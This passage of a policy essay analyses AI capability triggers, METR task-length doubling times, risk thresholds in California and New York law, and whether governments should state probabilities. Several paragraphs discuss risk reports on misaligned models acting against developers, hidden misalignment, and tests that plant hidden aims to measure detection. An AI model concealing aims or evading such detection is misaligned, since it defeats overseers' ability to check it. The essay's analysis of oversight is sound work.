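Limits and triggers also assume that somebody acts on a positive result. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint by policy advocate Nathan Calvin that version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy drops the company's commitments to slow or stop on its own when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, the company can also change the policy at any time.

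Flexibility may be sensible, but it adds another probability, the chance that the company acts on a positive result. If a company acted on only half of its positive results, the rule would catch 40 percent of dangerous models and block 5 percent of harmless ones. It would be best only for priors between about 0.25 and 3.1 percent. An outsider whose prior is 5 percent could therefore accept the original rule and reasonably reject the flexible one.

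### How far below the danger must a trigger sit?

Even a perfect test is no use if the response comes too late. The lead time is the time between a model meeting the trigger and the response being in place. If a capability doubles at a steady rate, the trigger must sit at least this far below the dangerous level:

number of doublings = lead time / doubling time

If a response takes 12 months and capability doubles every 4 months, capability will double 3 times before the response is complete, so the trigger must be set at an eighth of the dangerous level. If capability doubles every 7 months, it will double about 1.7 times in that period, and the trigger can be set at just under a third of the dangerous level.

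The best-known measurements of this kind come from METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ranks models by the length of the software tasks they complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured in the hours a human expert would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) cites the earlier finding that this length doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025. By October 2026, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 129 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 104 to 158 days, according to *METR Benchmarking*.

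Suppose, for illustration, that AI becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take an expert 160 hours (about a month of work), and that the response takes a year.

| Doubling time | Doublings below the danger | Share of the dangerous level | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | 30% | 49 hours |
| 158 days | 2.3 | 20% | 32 hours |
| 129 days | 2.8 | 14% | 23 hours |
| 4 months | 3.0 | 13% | 20 hours |
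| 104 days | 3.5 | 9% | 14 hours |

The same formula can also be used to work out what pace of progress a trigger assumes. Officials who put the trigger at 49 hours are acting as though task length won't double faster than every 7 months. If it doubles every 129 days, AI gets from 49 hours to 160 in a little over 7 months. The response then arrives nearly 5 months late, when AI can already do tasks more than twice as long as the dangerous ones. Setting the trigger therefore requires a forecast of the pace over the next year, though not a view on whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

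Even a METR researcher has misjudged that pace. When the researcher made a set of forecasts for 2026, the best model on METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, could manage tasks of about five hours, and the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A month later the researcher wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, because the forecasts already looked much too conservative. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, another LessWrong post, predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Growth could also speed up. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, three doublings take 10.8 months instead of 12.

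The triggers are also hard to measure reliably. METR warns that its results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks, so only the 14-hour trigger in the table is within the reliable range. Even within that range, the top of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, a difference equal to about five months of AI progress at the current pace. The data is weakest for long tasks, because METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

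Officials must then add any delay in learning the results. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and doesn't cover every release. A deeper review takes longer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on November 5 and covered the models Anthropic had on July 15. At the current pace, task length would have grown by about 80 percent in those 113 days.

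Nobody knows the dangerous level, either. If it is 80 hours rather than 160, a trigger set for the 129-day doubling time goes off 129 days too late. An official who gives the lower figure a 20 percent chance and still sets the trigger at 23 hours accepts a 20 percent chance of being late.

### Compute, research and an ambiguous alarm

Lawmakers usually prefer a trigger that is easier to measure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Compute gives unusually long notice because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, after two years a model trained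 with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations could do what once took 10^26. A legislature that leaves the threshold unchanged for two years is assuming that efficiency will improve more slowly than this, or that models of that ability are unlikely to be dangerous.

A crude trigger is easier to defend when the response imposes little burden. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Suppose these duties would prevent the harm, and missing a danger is 5,000 times as bad as imposing them needlessly. The highest prior probability of danger at which it makes sense to wait for a capability test then falls to 0.09 percent. Anyone with a higher prior should impose the duties on every large model without waiting, which is roughly what a compute threshold does. The same threshold would be much harder to justify as a trigger for a ban.

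Sarma and colleagues at RAND suggest two triggers that follow capability more closely. They say governments should revise plans that assume long timelines when AI can complete multiweek software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. Two working weeks come to 80 hours, but METR's measurements become unreliable at 16 hours. At the current pace, AI would take about ten months to get from 16-hour tasks to 80-hour ones, and officials relying on METR's present tasks couldn't track its progress during that time.

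The second trigger depends on what counts as automation. In his list of complaints, Calvin cites the figure that Claude, Anthropic's AI, now "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks. Anthropic could be halfway to RAND's trigger or past it, depending on how many of the other tasks Claude does under a person's direction and whether "substantially automated" includes them.

Sarma and colleagues have practical reasons for not treating such indicators as trip wires. AI has already passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks designed to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people dispute their significance when a model reaches them. This is a fair description of what has happened, but if meeting a trigger only starts a reassessment, the lead time has to include the reassessment. With a doubling time of 129 days,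 a six-month inquiry means setting the trigger another 1.4 doublings lower. Until the trigger is met, the government also keeps planning on longer timelines, so those timelines are its working forecast.

Anthropic may already have passed one of its triggers, the early warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR thought it plausible that the models of July 15 had crossed this threshold, though it agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from them was low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis on the blog ai.rud.is, notes that models now score too well on Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area for the tests to tell them apart. Anthropic also updated the threshold after its previous report.

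In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible readings, and that Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers then have to fall back on their priors, which leads to the disagreement the trigger was supposed to prevent. Suppose the evidence is twice as likely if the models crossed the threshold as if they did not. A reader who started out thinking a crossing was 10 percent likely should now think it about 18 percent likely, and one who started at 60 percent should move to 75 percent.

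### How much risk do the laws tolerate?

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and help with a biological weapon. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and barred the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Later amendments dropped the ban and brought the act's definition close to California's.

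The definition specifies the size of the harm exactly but gives no probability. A 1 percent chance of 51 deaths is probably material, and a one in a billion chance probably isn't, but the definition doesn't set the line between them. Courts might borrow from American securities law, where the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its size. On that reading, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a million deaths could be material even if the same chance of 51 deaths was not. If "material" instead means above some fixed probability, either both risks are material or neither is.

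New York's original word, "unreasonable", would have let courts weigh the risk against the cost of avoiding it, much as the Hand rule does. A developer could then have defended a higher risk by showing that a safer model would have cost far more.

The definition also doesn't specify a time period or a number of models. If 20 models each have an independent 1 percent yearly risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 18 percent. A regulator who would tolerate a 1 percent risk from one model might well reject an 18 percent risk from all 20.

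SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but it lets them choose those thresholds. This is defensible while nobody knows how to measure the risk well, and publication at least lets outsiders criticise the choice. However, two companies can comply with the law while tolerating very different probabilities of catastrophe.

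### "Low" and "very low"

Some industries do attach numbers to such words. Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe require catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as less than about one in a billion per flight hour. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that AI companies set limits on risk too, as combinations of likelihood and severity. But because it considers estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide most cases directly, it recommends that companies use the risk limits to help set limits on capability, then rely mainly on the capability limits.

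Deriving a capability limit from a risk limit takes several estimates. Suppose a company will accept a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that someone uses its model to kill 1,000 people. If ten people a year would try, each may have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. If their chance without the model is 1 in a million, the model may make them up to ten times as likely to succeed, and the company can design a test around that figure. But if 100 people would try, they would use up the whole allowance without any help from the model. So a capability limit that includes no probabilities can still depend on a guess about how many people would attempt mass murder.

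AI companies' own frameworks mostly describe likelihood in words, not numbers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is much larger than the harm in SB 53. It calls for safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, but "sufficiently" doesn't specify what probability is acceptable.

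*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". These labels don't show whether the risk rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 or from 1 to 5 percent.

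Verbal scales assign different probabilities to the same phrase. "Very unlikely" means at most 10 percent in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and 5 to 20 percent in the standards for US intelligence analysts. A 10 percent chance of catastrophe would be an extraordinary risk to accept.

Verbal probabilities also make it hard to check how a company combines its evidence. Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment running throughout its models is "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims, two rated "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Weaker claims like these can support a stronger conclusion if the evidence behind them is independent enough. Suppose "unlikely" means 20 percent, "somewhat unlikely" means 35 percent, and someone with no evidence would start at even odds. If the four lines of evidence are independent, the combined probability is about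 1.8 percent. If they all reflect the same underlying evidence, it stays at about 20 percent. The conclusion therefore depends on how independent they are, which is another judgment about likelihood.

METR has checked these ratings several times. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support a rating of "very low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect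 a higher risk. The review was fairly light, as the three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

Their doubt about the methods matters more than their agreement with the rating. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is higher than "low". If Anthropic's methods would rate the risk "low" 95 percent of the time when it is low, and 70 percent of the time when it is higher, then seeing that rating should reduce the 10 percent only to 7.6 percent, so most of the reader's confidence that the risk is low would come from what they believed before reading the report.

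The agreement rests on models being safe because they can't do much, so it will last only until their successors can do more. At the pace METR has measured, the length of the tasks AI can manage grows about sevenfold in a year.

Companies can also discover that an earlier rating was wrong. According to the ai.rud.is analysis, Anthropic retroactively worsened one of its ratings for chemical and biological weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which screen for dangerous use. If the company had stated a probability, outsiders could have judged how far off that estimate was.

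### A shared limit on capability

In the newest proposal, made on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked AI companies to agree on capability thresholds that none of them would cross until researchers can better understand and monitor their models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, among other reports). Pachocki's measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text it has not seen, with lower scores being better. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures on a logarithmic scale: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for recent models. Pachocki writes that transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to emerge below 0.8.

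A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, made the idea company policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, concludes that the proposal amounts to no limits at all.

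Altman and Brockman tie the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do, which researchers can test. But the limit has no number, and setting one would require a judgment about likelihood. On a scale where 0.08 separates GPT-3.5 from GPT-4, the choice between 0.76 and 0.72 matters a great deal. Suppose scores fall by 0.04 a year and safeguards take a year to build. A limit of 0.76 then makes sense for someone who thinks models become unmanageable at about 0.72, but comes too late for someone who thinks it happens at 0.74.

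Leaving the number open may also make agreement less likely. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations, in which players lose everything unless they jointly contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe. When players don't know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among those who want to cooperate, because each expects less from the others.

Even an agreed limit on perplexity might let dangerous models through. A company could perhaps stay within the limit and add dangerous abilities through reinforcement learning, which need not improve the prediction of text. The limit would then miss many dangerous models, and more of them once companies adapt to it. Pachocki regards perplexity as a reliable guide to raw capability even as other benchmarks become outdated. A sceptic could agree with Pachocki about when superintelligence will arrive and still estimate very differently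 how likely a model within the limit is to be dangerous.

### A nearer forecast

People who favour triggers can accept nearly all of this and still think them the best option. A trigger replaces a forecast about decades with one about the next year or so, which observers can check while the result still matters. METR published its 7-month doubling time in March 2025 and noted that progress might recently have sped up. It replaced that figure with a much shorter doubling time in January 2026, sooner than anyone could have corrected a forecast for 2050.

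Officials can also agree on a trigger while disagreeing a good deal about the likelihood of danger. In the first example, the top of the range is 33 times the bottom, so officials who put the chance of danger at 0.5 percent and 5 percent should both wait for the test. An official who expects danger only in the distant future has another reason to agree, since the trigger should rarely go off before then and will impose little burden.

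Researchers can measure some of the probabilities by deliberately training models to have dangerous abilities or hidden aims, then counting how many a test catches. Anthropic cites experience with adversarially designed training as one of its four reasons for thinking hidden misalignment very unlikely. The measured catch rate is better than a guess, but it is probably too high, because the models that matter most may be better at hiding than the ones researchers build.

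The defence is strongest when the lead time is short. If a response takes 12 months, the uncertainty in METR's doubling time means the trigger could belong anywhere from 9 to 20 percent of the dangerous level. If the government has already passed the laws and trained the staff, and can respond in a month, the range is 82 to 88 percent. Officials who disagree about the pace of AI could then set almost the same trigger.

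## Does stating the weights improve policy?

A regulator who blocks AI models only after a positive test could publish the range of probabilities that would justify the rule. With the costs and error rates used earlier, the rule makes sense if a model has between a 0.25 and an 8.3 percent chance of being dangerous. Supporters of disclosure expect such statements to improve decisions, while critics expect readers to mistake guesses for measurements.

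### What a stated number allows

When agencies write down the probabilities behind their decisions, anyone can compare them and find inconsistencies that would go unnoticed if each agency had only called the risk serious. Suppose a health ministry buys a measure that is worthwhile only if the yearly probability of an AI-assisted pandemic is above 1 percent, while the interior ministry turns down another that would be worthwhile at 0.1 percent. Unless something other than the risk explains the difference, at least one ministry has made a mistake.

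Critics can also challenge a stated probability directly, without having to guess what it is. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the plan about a 30 percent chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that the general who wrote this expected readers to take it as "not too good", while Kennedy took it as favourable. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) recalls that General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan in 2009 because this offered "the best prospect for success". The option with the best prospects may still be too unlikely to succeed to justify sending the soldiers, and McChrystal's report gave no probability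 that would let readers judge this.

Forecasters who give numbers also build a record that can be scored for accuracy. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, reports the chance that users of Metaculus, where Hickman worked, gave to Russia invading Ukraine before 2023. It was 34 percent in mid-December 2021, 45 percent on January 28 and 70 percent on February 11, 13 days before the invasion. Those forecasts score 0.44, 0.30 and 0.09. President Biden's remark in January that an invasion was a "distinct possibility" can't be scored. Tetlock (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, hopes that contests scored this way can make progress possible in stalled policy debates.

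### What would more information be worth?

Stated probabilities also let analysts work out which research is worth funding. Information is valuable to a decision maker only if it might change the decision.

An official facing the earlier choice between heavy action, moderate action and waiting gives early, middling and late arrival chances of 30, 30 and 40 percent. Moderate action has the lowest expected loss, at $28 billion. If the official could learn the true date before choosing, the loss would be $40 billion for early arrival, $20 billion for middling and zero for late, an average of 0.3 × 40 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = $18 billion. Perfect information is therefore worth $10 billion, which is the most any study could be worth.

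Suppose researchers offer a study that reports whether AI will arrive early and is right 80 percent of the time, whatever the truth. The chance that it reports early arrival is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38 percent. After that result, the official should put early arrival at 0.24/0.38, about 63 percent, and switch to heavy action. After the opposite result, the official should put it at about 10 percent and stay with moderate action. Each result adds this much to the expected loss:

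Early arrival reported, heavy action: 0.24 × 40 + 0.06 × 30 + 0.08 × 25 = 13.4

Early arrival not reported, moderate action: 0.06 × 60 + 0.24 × 20 + 0.32 × 10 = 11.6

The total is 25, so the study is worth up to $3 billion. If it were right only 60 percent of the time, it would be worth nothing, because moderate action would be as good as heavy action even if the study predicted early arrival.

A second official, who gives the three dates chances of 5, 30 and 65 percent, also prefers moderate action. But neither result of the study would change that preference, so this official should pay nothing for it. The table compares this study with an equally accurate one of whether AI will arrive late.

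| Question the study answers | Value to the first official | Value to the second official |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI arrive early? | $3 billion | Nothing |
| Will AI arrive late? | $1.2 billion | $3.6 billion |

The two officials choose the same policy today but should buy different research, which nobody could tell from their choice of policy.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes the best-known case against governments using estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to researchers making these estimates or companies using them. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons, so an official who acts on a forecaster's probability must be able to explain where it came from. Their main example is a ban on the open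 release of AI models, which would definitely burden some people because of a speculative danger.

Forecasters can justify a probability by pointing to similar past cases, known as a reference class. Car insurers use accidents among similar drivers. Choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate. Forecasters estimating the probability of extinction by AI have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from these about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

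A forecaster without past cases might rely on a tested theory. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size rises, so they can estimate how often a huge one should occur. No comparable theory exists for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the assumptions behind compute-centric forecasts as much less reliable than those behind the asteroid estimates, and compute-centric forecasts don't address loss of control.

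The remaining basis for a probability estimate is personal judgment. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters (forecasters with excellent records) spent months trying to persuade each other about the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3 percent among the experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters. A quarter of the experts gave 12 percent or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' explanations and found the kind of speculation that anybody might offer.

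A good record on elections is poor evidence that a forecaster can predict extinction, though people sometimes trust a forecaster's unexplained judgments because of a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor add that it is hard to tell from a record whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know every event's true probability, except that one never gives a figure below 1 percent. They calculate that an evaluator would need about a trillion forecasts from each to be 95 percent sure that the more accurate one scores better under the Brier score, or a hundred million under a logarithmic score.

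These figures are large because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both scores almost equally, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. If every event had a true probability below 1 percent, about 1,000 would be enough. Detecting a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1 in 10,000 would take about 100,000 questions on events rarer than that. The objection therefore holds for extinction, but an evaluator could realistically measure skill at judging risks of around 1 percent.

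Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates run high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to work on it, and in AI safety circles a high estimate can signal commitment. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero to something that then happens, so anyone who is unsure has a reason to choose a figure near the top of their range. This last point is weaker than the others, because someone who thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 1 in a million or 2 percent should report the average, about 1 percent, and an official who decides by expected value needs that average.

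Their essay's subtitle refers to speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification", meaning that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the chance of AI doom at 15 percent and considered this optimistic. Officials could do more damage by using the numbers in calculations. With billions of lives at stake, a 1 percent risk can seem to justify stopping AI development, so the error matters a great deal if the right figure is 0.01 percent.

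Narayanan and Kapoor see a use for forecasts of AI milestones, which people can score, if the milestone is meaningful. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this by performance in graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk. Their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, recommends resilience, meaning a better ability to cope with many kinds of shock, and makes reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. But deciding which uncertainty to reduce first is a value-of-information problem, which requires probabilities.

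### Hickman's reply and Englander's objection

Hickman replies that Narayanan and Kapoor make likelihood judgments too. Saying that restrictions would increase the risk leaves open by how much, and saying that a policy suits a range of estimates leaves open what the range is. The word "negligible" also expresses a probability, and different readers will interpret it differently.

To show what numbers add, Hickman imagines two people, one who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and another who puts it at 10 percent. Both would worry more after an AI-enabled cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day. The first gives such an attack a 1 percent chance and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives it an 80 percent chance and would raise the estimate only to 10.2 percent. The first person's numbers are inconsistent, because a 1 percent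 chance of an attack multiplied by a one in a thousand risk afterwards already gives one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. This error supports Hickman's case, since nobody could have found it if the first person had only called extinction "very unlikely".

Hickman thinks forecasts are worth making even without a good reference class, since the exercise can reveal which events would come before a catastrophe. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note an argument that every event is unique in some way, so whether it has precedents depends on how people define the class. In principle, that weakens the objection that there is no good reference class, but a forecaster still has to defend the class chosen. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* points out that this takes as much argument as estimating the risk in any other way. Anyone who uses past technologies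 to show that the risk is low also has to defend that choice of class.

Hickman is less convincing on track records. People who have been right about the pace of AI deserve more trust about its pace, but their record is only weak evidence that they can judge the risk of extinction, as Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued.

In a comment on the essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful. Englander is willing to require that policies help even if the risk is negligible, but thinks they should also help if it is high.

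The requirement that a policy help even if the risk is negligible therefore needs its own defence. Suppose a restriction on AI training would cost $5 billion and prevent 30 percent of the harm from a $1 trillion disaster. It fails the requirement, because at negligible risk it would cost $5 billion and bring almost no benefit. But its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the probability of disaster is above about 1.7 percent ($5 billion divided by $300 billion). An official who rejects the restriction for failing the requirement makes the same choice as someone who puts the probability below 1.7 percent.

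Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this misses their point, because they place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. On that view, a government needs a well-supported probability only when it restricts something. This is a coherent moral position, and an official can hold it without estimating the risk. But people who think a government also owes its citizens protection will ask it to justify inaction too.

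### What experiments have found

The main experiments on numerical probabilities come from foreign policy and climate science. Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 percentage forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of the range that a verbal phrase would cover and measured how much worse the Brier scores became. The table gives the average increase in error.

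| Verbal system | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Current official US phrases (seven ranges) | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal ranges | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Low, moderate or high confidence | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two ranges, as with "we judge" | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' losses look large partly because their original errors were small. A forecast of 1 percent for something that doesn't happen scores 0.0001. With only two ranges, that forecast is rounded to 25 percent, the midpoint of the lower range, and scores 0.0625.

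For AI catastrophes, the lowest range matters most. With seven equal ranges, it runs from 0 to 14 percent, so a risk of 0.1 percent and a risk of 10 percent both become 7 percent. Superforecasters lost a lot of accuracy from rounding in this range. For forecasters as a whole, rounding there made the average score worse but the median score slightly better, presumably because many were overconfident. The forecasts looked only 76 days ahead on average, so they can't show that anyone's percentages for 2040 contain useful detail.

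Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested the common fear that numbers make guesses look rigorous and encourage people to act on them. The researchers described fictional plans, such as a hostage rescue or a drone strike, and randomly gave each participant the likelihoods in words or in percentages. Numbers made people more cautious. Among 1,458 online respondents, support for acting was 0.45 points lower with percentages on a seven-point scale. Among 199 national security officials who read only the hostage plan, it was 0.81 points lower, and support for waiting for more information was almost a full point higher. In a separate group of 208 officials who read all three plans, however, support for acting was only 0.10 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

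The hostage plan suggests one explanation. In the verbal version, the hostages were "likely" to be at the site, and if they were, soldiers were "very likely" to get them out alive, which sounds promising. The numerical version put these chances at 65 and 80 percent, and a reader who multiplies them gets a 52 percent chance of success. But the researchers leave open whether people weighed the risks more carefully or were just wary of plans with numbers in them.

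Officials forecast less accurately when they had to produce the numbers themselves. In a second experiment, participants answered 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. Officials who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14 percent worse than those who chose from seven phrases, mainly because they gave more extreme answers. Other methods of converting the phrases to numbers gave a gap of 6 to 11 percent, and there was no significant gap among the better-performing half of participants.

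*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a later and larger study, found that verbal answers were overconfident too. It surveyed 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 57 percent of the time, and statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time. Statements they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time, so a ministry shouldn't take its staff's small probabilities at face value either. A randomly chosen group of the officials first read about this bias for about two minutes, and their average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest. Even 0.274 is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time. Working procedures may correct some of this overconfidence, since an earlier analysis of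 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found the forecasts too cautious.

The evidence that numbers help readers is strongest for climate reports. Budescu and colleagues showed nearly 11,000 people, in 17 languages, sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). One randomly chosen group saw phrases such as "very likely" and had a table of their meanings, while the other saw the range beside each phrase, such as "greater than 90%". People in every sample took the phrases to mean something closer to 50 percent than the writers intended, and the ranges brought them nearer to the intended meaning (Budescu 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, the share who understood the phrases as intended rose from 27 to 40 percent, so most people still misread them even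 with the ranges alongside.

None of these experiments set out to test forecasts about AI, and none followed a real policy to see whether it turned out better.

### Relying on a number and disclosing one

If an official estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 percent and calculates the best budget from that figure, the figure needs to be roughly right. The official could instead publish only a break-even probability, stating that a policy is worthwhile if the chance is above 2 percent. That statement can be true even if nobody has any idea what the actual chance is.

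Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against the first official. The experiments support detailed probabilities from practised forecasters on questions that resolve within months, but they don't support such probabilities for human extinction.

The argument has much less force against the second official, because dividing a cost by a benefit requires no reference class for extinction. Their view of legitimacy even seems to favour disclosure. If the public deserves an explanation for a restriction, it should know how likely the danger must be to justify the restriction.

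The experimental support for disclosing implied probabilities is indirect. People understood numbers better than phrases and didn't become more reckless after reading the numbers, but those numbers were estimates of how likely events were, not break-even probabilities. The case for disclosure rests mostly on the arithmetic, which depends on estimates of loss and effectiveness. For AI, those estimates can be nearly as speculative as the probability.

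### How disclosure could do harm

A published number can distort other people's estimates. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal quotes a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100 and got a median answer of 5 percent. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million. The likely cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number that comes to mind.

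A ministry might get a different reaction if it announces a break-even probability of 0.07 percent than if it announces 1 in 1,400, although the two are the same. If it then asks experts to estimate the actual risk, their answers may also drift towards the published figure. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the medians from the 2022 tournament to influence later forecasts in this way, bringing estimates closer together without new evidence.

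A single figure can also be falsely precise. The same $1 billion budget implied a risk of 0.018 percent over a decade under one formula and 2.4 percent under another, and publishing either figure alone would mislead people. Precise-looking steps can also hide a bad assumption. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He assumed that Trump had to survive six stages, with a 50 percent chance at each. titotal explains that Silver's mistake was probably to treat the stages as independent, when a candidate who gets through one is more likely to get through the next. Silver had published his steps along with the result, so readers could see where the estimate had gone wrong.

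Officials and companies may also misstate their estimates to get the decision they want. A $100 million measure that prevents a tenth of a $1 trillion disaster breaks even if the disaster has a 0.1 percent chance of happening. An agency that wants the money could describe a $10 trillion disaster instead, which lowers the threshold to 0.01 percent. A company that may release a model only if the risk is below 1 percent has a reason to report 0.9 percent. Scoring forecasts against outcomes can discourage misreporting for events that happen often, but not for extinction. Fear of blame can also keep people from giving numbers that others can check. Friedman notes that US intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting data on the accuracy of their judgments because the results could expose analysts to excessive criticism.

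Break-even probabilities are easier to check than forecasts. If the agency publishes its costs and loss estimates, a critic can replace the $10 trillion with $1 trillion and quickly recalculate the threshold. The company's 0.9 percent estimate is harder to challenge if it rests on the private judgment of its staff.

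## Does stating the weights reopen the dispute over timelines?

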